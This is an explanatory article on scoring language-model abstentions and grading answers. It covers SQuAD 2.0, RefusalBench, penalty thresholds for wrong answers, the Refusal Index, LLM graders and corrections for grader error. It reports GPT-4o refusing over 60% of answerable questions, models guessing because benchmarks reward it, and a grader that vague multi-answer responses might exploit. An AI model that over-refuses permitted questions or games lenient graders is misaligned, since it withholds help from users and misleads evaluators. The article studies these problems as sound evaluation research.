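SQuAD 2.0, the 2018 version of the reading-comprehension dataset, added questions that the passage doesn't answer and set an early convention for scoring abstentions. A system abstains by returning an empty string, and the reference for an unanswerable question is also an empty string. Exact match works as usual, because two empty strings are equal. Word-overlap F1 can't be calculated in the usual way when either string is empty, so the scoring script sets it to 1 if both are empty and to 0 if only one is. The script also reports results separately for questions with and without an answer.

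SQuAD 2.0 counts an empty string as the correct answer to an unanswerable question. This suited systems that copied spans from a passage, but a general-purpose model may return an empty string because it ran out of tokens while reasoning or because the software failed. Such a failure earns full credit on every unanswerable question. Requiring an explicit label such as "Not answerable" avoids this.

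If the answer and the reference are both empty lists, the Jaccard score is 0/0. Depending on the software, this can stop the program with an error or produce a missing value that spoils the average. The usual fix is to define the score as 1 when both lists are empty. If only the reference is empty, the ordinary formula gives 0.

Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, used this fix when they asked three models to list the misleading elements in charts. They had removed the misleading elements from 285 of the charts, so the correct answer for those was an empty list. They point out that the score is all-or-nothing on such charts. A model gets 0 whether it invents one misleading element or six.

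On the 285 corrected charts, Claude Opus 4.5 listed 250 invented faults, GPT-5.2 Pro 418 and Gemini 3 Flash 625, or about 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2 per chart. The average Jaccard score on those charts would show only how often each model returned an empty list, not how many faults it invented.

Another fix is to add 1 to the top and bottom of the Jaccard formula. An empty answer to an empty reference then scores 1, an answer with one invented item scores 1/2 and one with six scores 1/7. But a wrong one-item answer to a one-item reference also scores 1/3 instead of 0. Keeping the usual rule and reporting the number of invented items separately seems better.

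Under the all-or-nothing rule, if the reference is either empty or contains one particular item, listing that item raises the model's expected score only if the item is more likely than not to be correct. The same threshold applies under exact-set accuracy.

### RefusalBench

Muhamed and colleagues built their benchmark by introducing flaws into questions that models could already answer. For the single-passage version, they started with 100 questions that every leading model they tested had answered correctly. Language models then rewrote the question or passage using 176 methods, such as removing a necessary fact or adding a contradictory one. If a model fails on the altered version, it is therefore probably because of the alteration rather than a lack of knowledge.

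Each alteration is low, medium or high in strength. A low-strength alteration introduces a slight uncertainty that a good model should resolve, so the right response is still an answer. Medium and high strengths call for a refusal. The language models checked each other's work, and an item entered the benchmark only if all of them approved it. An expert then checked 180 items from each version and approved 93.1% of the single-passage items and 88.3% of the multi-document items.

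The models had to answer or give a refusal code for one of the six categories. A refusal with the wrong code counted as a failure. On the 1,600 single-passage items, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy, at 73.0%. On the 1,506 items with several documents, its accuracy fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%. Larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. These are 2025 models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

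The strict use of codes explains some of the low scores, because noticing a problem is easier than naming its category. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it named the right category in 54.1% of cases. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered.

Muhamed and colleagues also report an F1 for detecting when to refuse, on which GPT-4o did well. About two-thirds of the single-passage items call for a refusal, so a program that always refused would have a precision of about 2/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.80. GPT-4o's error rates imply an F1 of at most about 0.85, so a program could get most of GPT-4o's score without reading the question.

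### Charging for wrong answers

Separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions don't settle what a model should do when it is unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under this grading its expected score is higher than that of abstaining.

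Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. They argue that adding special tests for hallucination won't solve the problem while the main benchmarks still favour guessing. The incentive to guess follows from the scoring rule, but it is harder to establish how much of models' guessing it causes.

Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold t in the prompt and penalise wrong answers accordingly. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t). If a model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

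q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t).

Answering is worthwhile if q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t) is above 0. Multiplying by 1 − t gives q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t > 0, which simplifies to q > t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70%, it expects 0.70 − 0.30 × 3 = −0.20 points and should abstain. (Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. A penalty of 2 would make the threshold 2/3.)

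The table compares two models on 100 questions. One answers every question and gets 80 right. The other, more cautious model abstains on 40 and gets 57 right and 3 wrong.

| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Bold model | Cautious model | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 80 | 57 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 54 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 20 | 48 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −100 | 30 | 0 |

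The threshold should reflect how harmful a wrong answer is, so no single value suits every use. The comparison isn't quite fair to the bold model if its prompt didn't mention the penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated there. Some school exams have long worked this way. For example, a penalty of 1/4 on five-option questions corresponds to a threshold of 0.2, and a random guess then scores zero on average.

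Penalties for wrong answers also magnify the effect of scoring errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer can fail exact match because the references omit a valid alias. Under ordinary accuracy, that error lowers the model's score by 1 point. With t = 0.75, it lowers the score by 4, because the model loses the point it earned and receives a 3-point penalty. If the scorer mistakes an abstention for a wrong answer, the score drops by 3.

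If a scorer rejects a share e of right answers, answering beats abstaining only when (1 − e)q > t, where q is the probability that the answer is right and t is the threshold set by the penalty. With e = 10%, a threshold of 75% effectively becomes 83%, and at t = 0.9 even an answer that is sure to be right does no better on average than an abstention. In Kamalloo and colleagues' study, exact match rejected 27% of one retrieval system's right answers. At that error rate and t = 0.75, a model that got every answer right would score higher by abstaining. Penalty scoring therefore needs a more accurate scorer than ordinary accuracy does.

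### Whether models follow a stated threshold

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument, published in *Nature*, includes a test of four leading models with the threshold stated in the prompt. According to Moon, all four abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored below a program that always abstains.

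Moon's experiment tests whether a rise in abstention means a model is following the rule. The prompts used an equivalent form of the rule, in which an abstention earns t, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. At t = 0.75, all 12 small models scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. On the penalty scale, their averages ranged from −1.08 to −0.23 points per question. A model that answered every question and got 48% right would score −1.08.

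The wording of the prompt affected abstention much more than the threshold did. With the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points, but abstention was already above 90% and had little room to rise. Without the line, most models had plenty of room to abstain more, yet the higher threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. A model might also decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. Inconsistent patterns like this appeared on up to 40% of the questions for a single model.

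Moon also reviews work that found a partial response in larger models. In one study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Larger size also helped in at least one of Moon's own tests, where OLMo 2 32B averaged +0.33 points at t = 0.75.

Applying the threshold outside the model gave mixed results. Moon made each model answer every question, asked it whether its answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability. A program then kept only answers whose probability was above the threshold. The share of questions answered fell as the threshold rose, as it should, from 46% at t = 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at 0.5 but not at 0.75. At 0.75, it did worse than always abstaining when the conversion was based on one trivia dataset and the questions came from another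 that was harder for the models.

Training a model to follow thresholds worked only partly. OLMo 3 7B, trained on two thresholds, answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds mostly fixed this. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions it answered at 0.75 from 5% to 93%.

These results show that stating a threshold in the prompt isn't enough, at least for small models, so a benchmark that uses penalties should test several thresholds and check that models answer fewer questions as the threshold rises. The results don't refute Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives, because developers trained these models while most popular benchmarks still rewarded guessing.

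### The Refusal Index

A penalty score depends on both how often a model refuses and which questions it refuses. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed the Refusal Index to measure only which questions a model refuses. The index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. It is 1 if, for any two questions, the model is more likely to refuse the one it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

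One run of a benchmark shows only whether the model refused, not how likely it was to refuse. Pan and colleagues estimate the index from two runs.

1. The model answers the questions and may refuse any of them.
2. It gets the refused questions again, with instructions to answer them all.
3. The scorer counts the questions in four groups, according to whether the model refused at first and whether its answer was wrong.
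4. A statistical model assumes that each question has two hidden, normally distributed values, one for the tendency to refuse and one for the tendency to be wrong. It finds the correlation ρ between them that best fits the four counts.
5. The formula (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2) converts ρ into a rank correlation.

Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 questions and would get 50 wrong if it had to answer them all.

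| Wrong among the 50 refused | Wrong among the 50 answered | ρ | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

Pan and colleagues compared the index with other scores, including the F-score from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. That F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. It is 0.50 for a model with 40 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 40 refusals, and also for a model with 50 right and 50 wrong. The second model has 10 more right answers but 30 more wrong ones.

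They also used different prompts to vary how readily five models refused SimpleQA questions. The next table shows the relative change in each score between the runs with the fewest and the most refusals. The last column averages the absolute values of these changes, so rises and falls don't cancel out.

| Score | Average change | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | −0.80 | 0.80 |
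| Accuracy on attempted questions | +0.49 | 0.49 |
| F-score | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| Weighted score | −0.48 | 1.20 |
| Refusal Index | +0.07 | 0.18 |

The index was the most stable score, but it was less stable than its average change of +0.07 suggests, since it rose by 0.42 for Gemma 3 12B. The weighted score subtracts 0.2 for every attempted question, which matches Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.2 up to a constant factor. It should change when a model refuses more, because at that threshold a model loses points by refusing a question it has a 40% chance of getting right. The weighted score measures how useful a model's answers are at a given penalty for errors, while the index measures how well the model picks which questions to refuse.

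Across 16 models and five datasets, a model's family predicted the index better than its size did, and models with high accuracy didn't always have a high index. The index also fell when the prompt included a passage that lacked the answer.

A model with a high index isn't necessarily useful, because a model that refuses 95% of questions can have a high index if the few it answers are the ones it knows best. The index also can't be calculated from unanswerable questions alone, because the second run needs a reference answer for comparison. For two sets of questions with missing or contradictory information, Pan and colleagues had to mix in an equal number of ordinary questions to calculate it.

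## Language-model graders and how any scorer is checked

Language-model graders make errors, as string rules do. To check either kind of scorer, people mark a sample of answers by hand and count how often the scorer's marks match theirs.

### Grading with and without a reference

A grader normally receives the question, the reference answer and the response. Suppose the question is "Who designed the building?", the reference is "Ines Falk" and the response is "The architect was I. Falk." The grader only has to decide whether both names refer to the same person. Without the reference, it would have to answer the question itself.

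*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses one prompt for grading with a reference answer and another for grading without one. Both have the grader return 0 or 1. With a reference, the grader checks only whether the response matches it, not whether it is correct. The response must cover everything in the reference but can be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog", and numbers must be within 1% of the reference. Without a reference, the grader judges whether the response is correct as best it can from its own knowledge.

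One of their examples shows how much a reference can help. The question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K and showed every step, but that is the change for the gas alone. The surroundings lose the same amount, so the total, and the reference answer, is 0. A grader without the reference could easily make the same mistake and accept 2.89, but one that has it only needs to compare the two numbers.

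But checking an answer directly is sometimes easier than matching it to a reference. If a question asks for any odd number above 100, a grader can easily verify that 137 qualifies, and a stored reference of 101 doesn't help. Chandak and colleagues therefore limit their results to questions with one correct answer.

### Answer matching and multiple choice

Chandak and colleagues call one way of reusing multiple-choice tests "answer matching". The model answers the question in its own words, without the options, and a grader compares its response with the text of the correct option.

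They first tried this on hard problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, where a program can check the algebra and mark answers reliably. The table shows how well several methods agreed with that program on Qwen2.5-7B's answers. Scott's π measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 as grader, with the reference | 0.98 |
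| Qwen3 1.7B as grader, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 as grader, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Most probable option text | 0.07 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter grader given the reference answer did much better than a 671-billion-parameter grader without it. Ordinary multiple choice agreed poorly mainly because Qwen2.5-7B often picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve unaided, which accounted for 85% of the disagreements. Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its low π shows that it often gave credit for the wrong questions.

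Multiple-choice options can reveal the correct answer. In the entropy question, only the correct option had no unit. When Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to choose an option without seeing the question, it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score about 10%.

Their second test used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where many answers are phrases that no program can check. Two of the researchers independently marked about 800 responses per benchmark from four models. They kept only questions that had a single correct answer and that both considered specific enough to answer without the answer options, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond.

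When given the reference answer, larger DeepSeek and Llama models agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other, and even Qwen3-4B came close. Graders without the reference answer did worse. In more than 80% of their errors, DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini accepted a wrong answer.

These results show that recent models are good at matching responses to reference answers, but not that the references are complete or correct, because the human markers also judged each response against the reference. The selection removed more than half of the questions and favoured science and engineering, where questions more often have only one correct answer.

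Evaluating 17 models with answer matching cost no more than evaluating them with multiple choice. Models wrote longer responses when they saw the options, because they often solved the problem first and then went through the options if none matched their answer. The shorter responses without options saved about as much as the grader cost, or more.

### Checking graders against the facts

Feng, Zhang and Chen used a stricter test in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). They took 998 answers to trivia and search questions from EVOUNA, a collection that Wang, Cheng and colleagues released in 2023. Two annotators marked 400 of the answers for factual correctness, looking up the facts themselves without seeing the reference answers.

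The next table shows the average credit that each scorer withheld from right answers and gave to wrong ones. For scorers that return only 0 or 1, these are the false-negative and false-positive rates.

| Scorer | Credit lost on right answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| Word-overlap F1 | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| Substring containment | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| BEM, a trained classifier | 15.3% | 39.5% |
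| PEDANTS, a trained classifier | 16.4% | 31.8% |
| Language-model grader, right or wrong | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| FactForm | 8.2% | 7.3% |

The ordinary grader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the references, was far better than exact match but still rejected about a fifth of the right answers. Chandak and colleagues' study found near-human agreement, but the two studies used different standards. About 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA had marked wrong were factually right, often because the references were incomplete or out of date, and a grader that follows such a reference will reject a right answer.

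Feng and colleagues' method, FactForm, accepts a response that matches the reference. If the response doesn't match, the method also uses a short factual note. A language model writes the note from Wikipedia passages found using the question alone, so the response can't influence the evidence. The grader then fills in a fixed form, and a program turns the entries into a score.

FactForm cost $0.0034 per answer, about four times the ordinary grader's $0.0008. Its advantage came from answers that the original labels had rejected, and it was less accurate than the ordinary grader on answers they had accepted. The extra cost therefore makes sense mainly when the reference answers are incomplete, and a benchmark maker who can complete them may not need FactForm.

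### Cheaper matchers

BEM, from Bulian and colleagues, and PEDANTS, from Li and colleagues, are small classifiers that judge whether two answers are equivalent. In the comparison above, they rejected slightly fewer right answers than the ordinary grader but accepted about a third or more of the wrong ones. Substring containment, which needs no model, had a lower average error than either.

Another method that takes little compute uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another. In *Revisiting NLI*, Balamurali and Cheng (2025) gave an existing inference model two texts, the question with the response and the question with the reference, and took the probability that the first implies the second. They combined this probability with a flag for substring containment, with weights set by logistic regression.

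People marked 3,000 answers that five models gave to questions from five datasets. The combined matcher agreed with the human marks on 84.5% of answers, compared with 83.6% for both GPT-4o and inference alone, and 82.3% for BEM. (The paper's abstract gives 89.9%, which doesn't match its results table.) The lead over GPT-4o is 27 answers, so the two are practically tied. The inference model is several hundred times smaller than GPT-4o, if GPT-4o uses the 200 billion parameters that Balamurali and Cheng assume.

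These percentages look less impressive given that about 73% of the answers were right, as the paper's figures imply, so a program that accepted every answer would agree with people 73% of the time. A correlation measure that accounts for this gives 0.66 for the combined matcher, 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.55 for BEM.

GPT-4o's agreement is low for a leading model that was given the reference answer, and a newer grader or a better prompt might do better than the combined matcher. Small language models can be poor graders, though. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.004, almost the same as marking at random. The combined matcher's containment flag is positive even when a response mentions the reference answer only to reject it.

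### Errors that graders make

A grader can be too lenient towards answers that are vague or name several possibilities. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether models could exploit this. Their matching prompt may even allow it, because the grader is supposed to accept extra correct answers without assessing correctness. A grader following these instructions could accept "Canberra or Sydney" for "Canberra".

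Other prompts are stricter. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents. Its grader rejects a partial list that includes wrong items, "50" when the reference is "$50 million", and a correct answer if the response is several sentences long. So two graders can give the same response different marks because their instructions differ, even if both follow them perfectly.

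The strictness of the grading was the main problem in *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about South Korean fire-safety law. GPT-4o marked an answer right if it was factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive compared with the National Fire Agency's official reply.

One question asked whether any part of an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The official reply was that an exemption for places open to outside air might apply, with advice to ask the local fire station. The model listed that exemption along with several others. The human markers accepted the answer, but the grader rejected it, probably because it left out the advice to ask the fire station. Chae and colleagues also say the grader rejected answers that were correct but less specific than the reference, so a response could fail for saying too much or too little.

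The grader was also sometimes too lenient. One question concerned the first fire inspection of a military building with no recorded approval date. The official reply was to ask the Ministry of National Defense for the date, while the model's answer was to consult the regulations or ask the fire authorities. The grader accepted this general advice, but the human markers did not. Chae and colleagues are inconsistent about this case, since they call the model's advice sound in one of their comments.

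A grader can also misjudge the form of an answer. In *ReCoQA*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared grading by GPT-OSS-120B with exact match on questions about buying homes in China. On questions that asked for a list in any order, the model marked some correct lists wrong because their order differed from the reference. On "how many" questions, it accepted answers that listed the items without giving a number.

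These errors hardly changed the overall scores. The grader's score differed from exact match by 0.03 to 0.31 percentage points for the four models tested. On a test set of about 2,900 questions, the largest difference is about nine answers. The wrongly rejected lists and wrongly accepted counts may have been rare, or may have cancelled each other out.

A program can easily avoid both errors by comparing lists as sets and checking for a number before it calls the grader. Matching list items and then grading each one, as ListQA does, also makes their order irrelevant.

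Some graders can decline to give a mark, which is another source of error. For four graders that Feng and colleagues tested during development, 79% to 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were right. Counting those answers as wrong would create many false negatives. "Cannot judge" was also among the least repeatable verdicts when the same grader ran twice.

### Marking a sample by hand

To measure a scorer's errors, people need to mark answers from the models and questions that it will score. They should not see the scorer's marks, and they need written rules for cases such as a year given in place of a full date. It helps to have two people mark each answer independently, because their disagreements show how clear the rules are. In Chae and colleagues' study, the two markers had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88.

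A check against human marks also depends on what people were asked to judge. If they judge whether a response matches the reference, the check measures matching. If they look up the facts, it also measures the effect of incomplete references, so a grader can do well on the first check and badly on the second.

A grader's final error rate should be measured on answers that weren't used to improve its prompt. MADQA revised its grader's prompt over several rounds, each time reviewing disagreements on 100 answers. Agreement on separate answers rose from 82% to 90%. After these revisions, 200 answers were marked to measure the finished grader's errors.

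A random sample is simplest, but it may contain few errors. Feng and colleagues marked all 167 answers on which their method disagreed with at least one ordinary grader, and 233 chosen at random from the other 831. In the results, they counted each of the 233 as 831/233 (about 3.6) answers so that the disagreements would not be overrepresented.

The results go into a two-by-two table. This one shows the marks in Chae and colleagues' study, as percentages of all the answers checked.

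| | People: right | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: right | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Grader: wrong | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader accepted, here 61.2/72.0, or 85.0%. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejected, here 27.1/28.0, or 96.8%. The grader rejected 15% of the right answers and accepted 3.2% of the wrong ones, so its score of 62.1% is almost 10 points below the human score.

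The same calculation works for a string rule. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, exact match had a sensitivity of 17.9% and a specificity of 99.0%, so it rejected nearly all the wrong answers but also most of the right ones.

### Agreement beyond chance

The grader and the people in the statute-law study agreed on 61.2% + 27.1% = 88.3% of answers. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If the grader accepted 62.1% of answers at random, it would agree with people on 0.621 × 0.720 + 0.379 × 0.280 = 55.3% of them. Cohen's κ measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the grader covers:

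κ = (0.883 − 0.553)/(1 − 0.553) = 0.74.

Scott's π has the same form but calculates chance agreement from the average of the two pass rates. Here it also comes to 0.74.

Correcting for chance agreement keeps an uninformative scorer from appearing accurate. A program that accepted every answer in this study would match the human judgments 72% of the time, but its κ would be 0.

However, κ also depends on how many answers are right. Suppose the same grader, with the same sensitivity and specificity, marked a stronger model that got 95% of the questions right. The grader would agree with people on 85.6% of answers, but chance agreement would rise to 77.8%, so κ would fall to 0.35 even though the grader was just as good at recognising right and wrong answers.

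For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing graders by sensitivity and specificity. They use Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1, or balanced accuracy, which is the average of the two. Both measures rank graders in the same order. For the statute-law grader, J is 0.82 and balanced accuracy is 0.91.

Plain accuracy can favour the wrong grader when one kind of answer is rare. In an example from Collot and colleagues, two graders look for safety violations, which occur in 8.3% of responses. Grader A finds 76% of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the safe responses. Grader B finds 57% and clears 92%. B has the higher accuracy, 90% compared with 85%, because most responses are safe. But Youden's J is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B, so A's scores reflect more of the true difference between two models.

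Raw agreement can also mislead for other reasons. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language models on choosing the better of two responses, a different task from matching a reference. They report that a grader with 85% raw agreement on the MT-Bench benchmark had a κ of only about 0.48. Chance explains only part of that gap, because 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70 with two equally common verdicts. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while κ apparently includes them.

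A consistent grader isn't necessarily accurate. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, so it gave nearly the same verdicts when they repeated the test. But it chose the response in one position about 69% of the time, although each response appeared in both positions. Running a grader twice would not reveal such a bias.

### Correcting the score

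Once sensitivity and specificity are known, they can be used to correct the average score. Let p be the true share of right answers and s the share that the scorer accepts. The scorer accepts some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones, so

s = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with p gives

s = 1 − specificity + p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

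Solving for p gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

p = (s + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the statute-law study, using the unrounded rates from the table,

p = (0.621 + 0.968 − 1)/(0.850 + 0.968 − 1) = 0.720.

The corrected score must equal the human score of 72.0%, because the sensitivity and specificity come from the same answers as the uncorrected score of 62.1%. The match therefore doesn't confirm that the correction works. The correction is useful for scores on answers that nobody marked by hand.

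Chae and colleagues also report grader scores for GPT-4o with different amounts of legal text. The next table shows these scores corrected on the assumption that the grader's error rates were the same for each amount of text.

| Documents given to GPT-4o | Grader's score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 26.0% |
| Five found by a search program | 44.0% | 49.9% |
| The relevant documents | 59.0% | 68.2% |

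The correction is larger for higher scores because the grader has more right answers to reject. At a score of about 17.6%, the false negatives and false positives would cancel out. Below that, the correction would lower the score.

The correction also widens the gaps between scores, because it divides each gap by Youden's J, which is 0.82 here. The difference between giving GPT-4o the relevant documents and using the search program rises from 15.0 to 18.3 points.

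If J is close to 0, small errors in the observed score become large errors in the corrected one. For exact match in Feng and colleagues' comparison, J is only 0.17, so a 1-point error in s changes the corrected score by almost 6 points. A scorer that poor needs replacing rather than correcting. The formula can also give impossible values. With the statute-law grader's error rates, an observed score of 2% would become −1.5%, which should be reported as 0%.

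The correction estimates that GPT-4o got about 68% of the answers right when given the relevant documents, but it doesn't show which rejected answers deserved credit. It also assumes that the grader's error rates apply to the new answers. A grader that penalises extra detail will reject more right answers from a model that writes long lists. If error rates differ between models, using one correction for all of them can still leave the ranking wrong.

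### How many answers to mark

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates, and a small hand-marked sample makes them uncertain. If a benchmark has n scored answers and a separate hand-marked sample has a right answers and b wrong ones, the approximate standard error of the corrected score is

√[s(1 − s)/n + p² × Se(1 − Se)/a + (1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/b]/J,

where Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Adding more benchmark questions reduces only the first term. The other two depend on how many answers people mark.

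Chae and colleagues give their two-by-two table in percentages, without the number of answers. The next table shows how uncertain the corrected score of 68.2% would be for three possible sample sizes, if 72% of the marked answers were right. It includes only the uncertainty from hand-marking.

| Answers marked by hand | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±10.4 points |
| 200 | ±5.2 points |
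| 800 | ±2.6 points |

The correction raises the score by 9.2 points. With 50 marked answers, the margin of error would be larger than the correction, so it would be unclear whether the score needed raising. Halving the margin takes four times as many marked answers.

For a single model, it may be simpler to report the hand marks directly. A random sample of 200 answers would measure an accuracy of 68% to within about 6.5 points, without a grader or a correction. That margin is only slightly wider than ±5.2, which leaves out the first term of the formula. The correction saves more work when one hand-marked sample covers many scores, as long as the error rates are similar.

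For a model that gets most questions right, the uncertainty comes mainly from sensitivity. In the example with 200 marked answers, sensitivity accounts for almost nine-tenths of the variance due to hand-marking. Specificity matters more for a weak model, because most of its answers are wrong.

*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* corrects the MADQA grader's scores for its measured error rates. On 200 hand-marked answers, the grader had a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 100%. With those values, the correction raises a raw score of 80% to 81.6% and a raw score of 20% to 20.4%.

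However, a grader with a measured specificity of 100% may still accept some wrong answers. If 60 of the 200 answers were wrong and the grader rejected them all, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 5%. At that rate, the strong model's corrected score would fall only from 81.6% to 80.6%, but the weak model's would fall by about a fifth, from 20.4% to 16.1%. The formula also assumes that every mark is either right or wrong, so it doesn't cover the half credit that MADQA gives to some answers with the right content in the wrong format.

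## How the choice of metric changes model rankings

A scorer that makes many mistakes can still put models in the right order. If a fraction p of a model's answers are right, its expected score is

s = (1 − specificity) + p × J,

where J is Youden's J, or sensitivity + specificity − 1. When sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model, s depends only on p, and it rises with p as long as the two rates add up to more than 1. The better model then has the higher expected score, even if the scorer rejects most right answers.

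Collot and colleagues show, however, that such a scorer multiplies the true gap between the models by J, and a smaller gap is harder to distinguish from noise. Suppose two models with true accuracies of 70% and 65% each answer 200 questions. A perfect scorer would rank them correctly about 86% of the time, and a scorer with a sensitivity and specificity of 75% would do so about 69% of the time. More questions would bring both figures close to 100%.

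Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 comparisons of five models to find the best way to choose among three graders. The grader with the highest balanced accuracy also ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases. Choosing by plain accuracy found the best grader for ranking in 67.5% of cases, and choosing by F1 did so in 61.7%. But each simulated grader had the same error rates on every model, while a real grader's error rates often differ between models.

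### Errors that depend on the model

Suppose model A is right on 70% of questions but answers in long sentences, so exact match accepts only 60% of its right answers. Model B is right on 60% of questions and answers briefly, so exact match accepts 95% of its right answers. If there are no false positives, A scores 0.70 × 0.60 = 42% and B scores 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%. Testing on more questions would not correct the ranking, because these are the expected scores. For A to score higher than B, exact match would have to accept more than 81% of A's right answers.

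The scorer's error rate can also differ between models that write the same way. Suppose a test has 100 questions about numbers and 100 about names, and the scorer accepts every correct number but only 60% of correct names.

| Model | Right numbers | Right names | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50 | 80 | 65% | 49% |
| D | 80 | 40 | 60% | 52% |

The scorer treats both models' answers alike, but more of C's right answers are names, so C loses more credit and drops behind D.

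False positives can have the same effect. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), a study of what an agent should retrieve from its memory, reports that a grader marked between 11% and 65% of abstentions as correct, depending on the retrieval policy. If two policies each abstained on 40% of questions, this could add 4 points to one score and 26 to the other. The grader was also inconsistent, with accuracy ranging from 30% to 38% when it scored the same 50 outputs 20 times. The researchers based their results on string rules instead of grader scores, and noted wherever containment and exact match led to different conclusions.

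### The effect of long answers

The prompt alone can change the length of a model's answers enough to distort a comparison. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini with three answering prompts on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long personal conversations. Word-overlap F1 was 18.7% with the first prompt, 36.1% with the second and 52.9% with the third, which asked for terse answers. The study attributes the whole difference to wordiness. For example, against the reference "Sweden", the answer "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40, or 0.50 under the SQuAD rules, which remove "the". If a developer tested a new memory system with the terse prompt and compared it with a rival's published score from the first prompt, the new system could appear 34 points better even if it were no better than the rival.

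*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) compares nine models on the same 400 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, using three marking methods. Base models are trained only to continue text, while chat models are trained further for conversation. The table shows how many answers each method accepted.

| Model | People | Containment | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 366 | 280 | 233 |
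| Llama-2 70B base | 335 | 272 | 255 |
| Llama-2 13B base | 291 | 240 | 224 |
| Llama-2 70B chat | 289 | 238 | 145 |
| Mistral 7B base | 287 | 229 | 238 |
| Llama-2 7B base | 250 | 203 | 187 |
| Mistral 7B chat | 243 | 176 | 81 |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 226 | 185 | 1 |
| Llama-2 7B chat | 224 | 156 | 96 |

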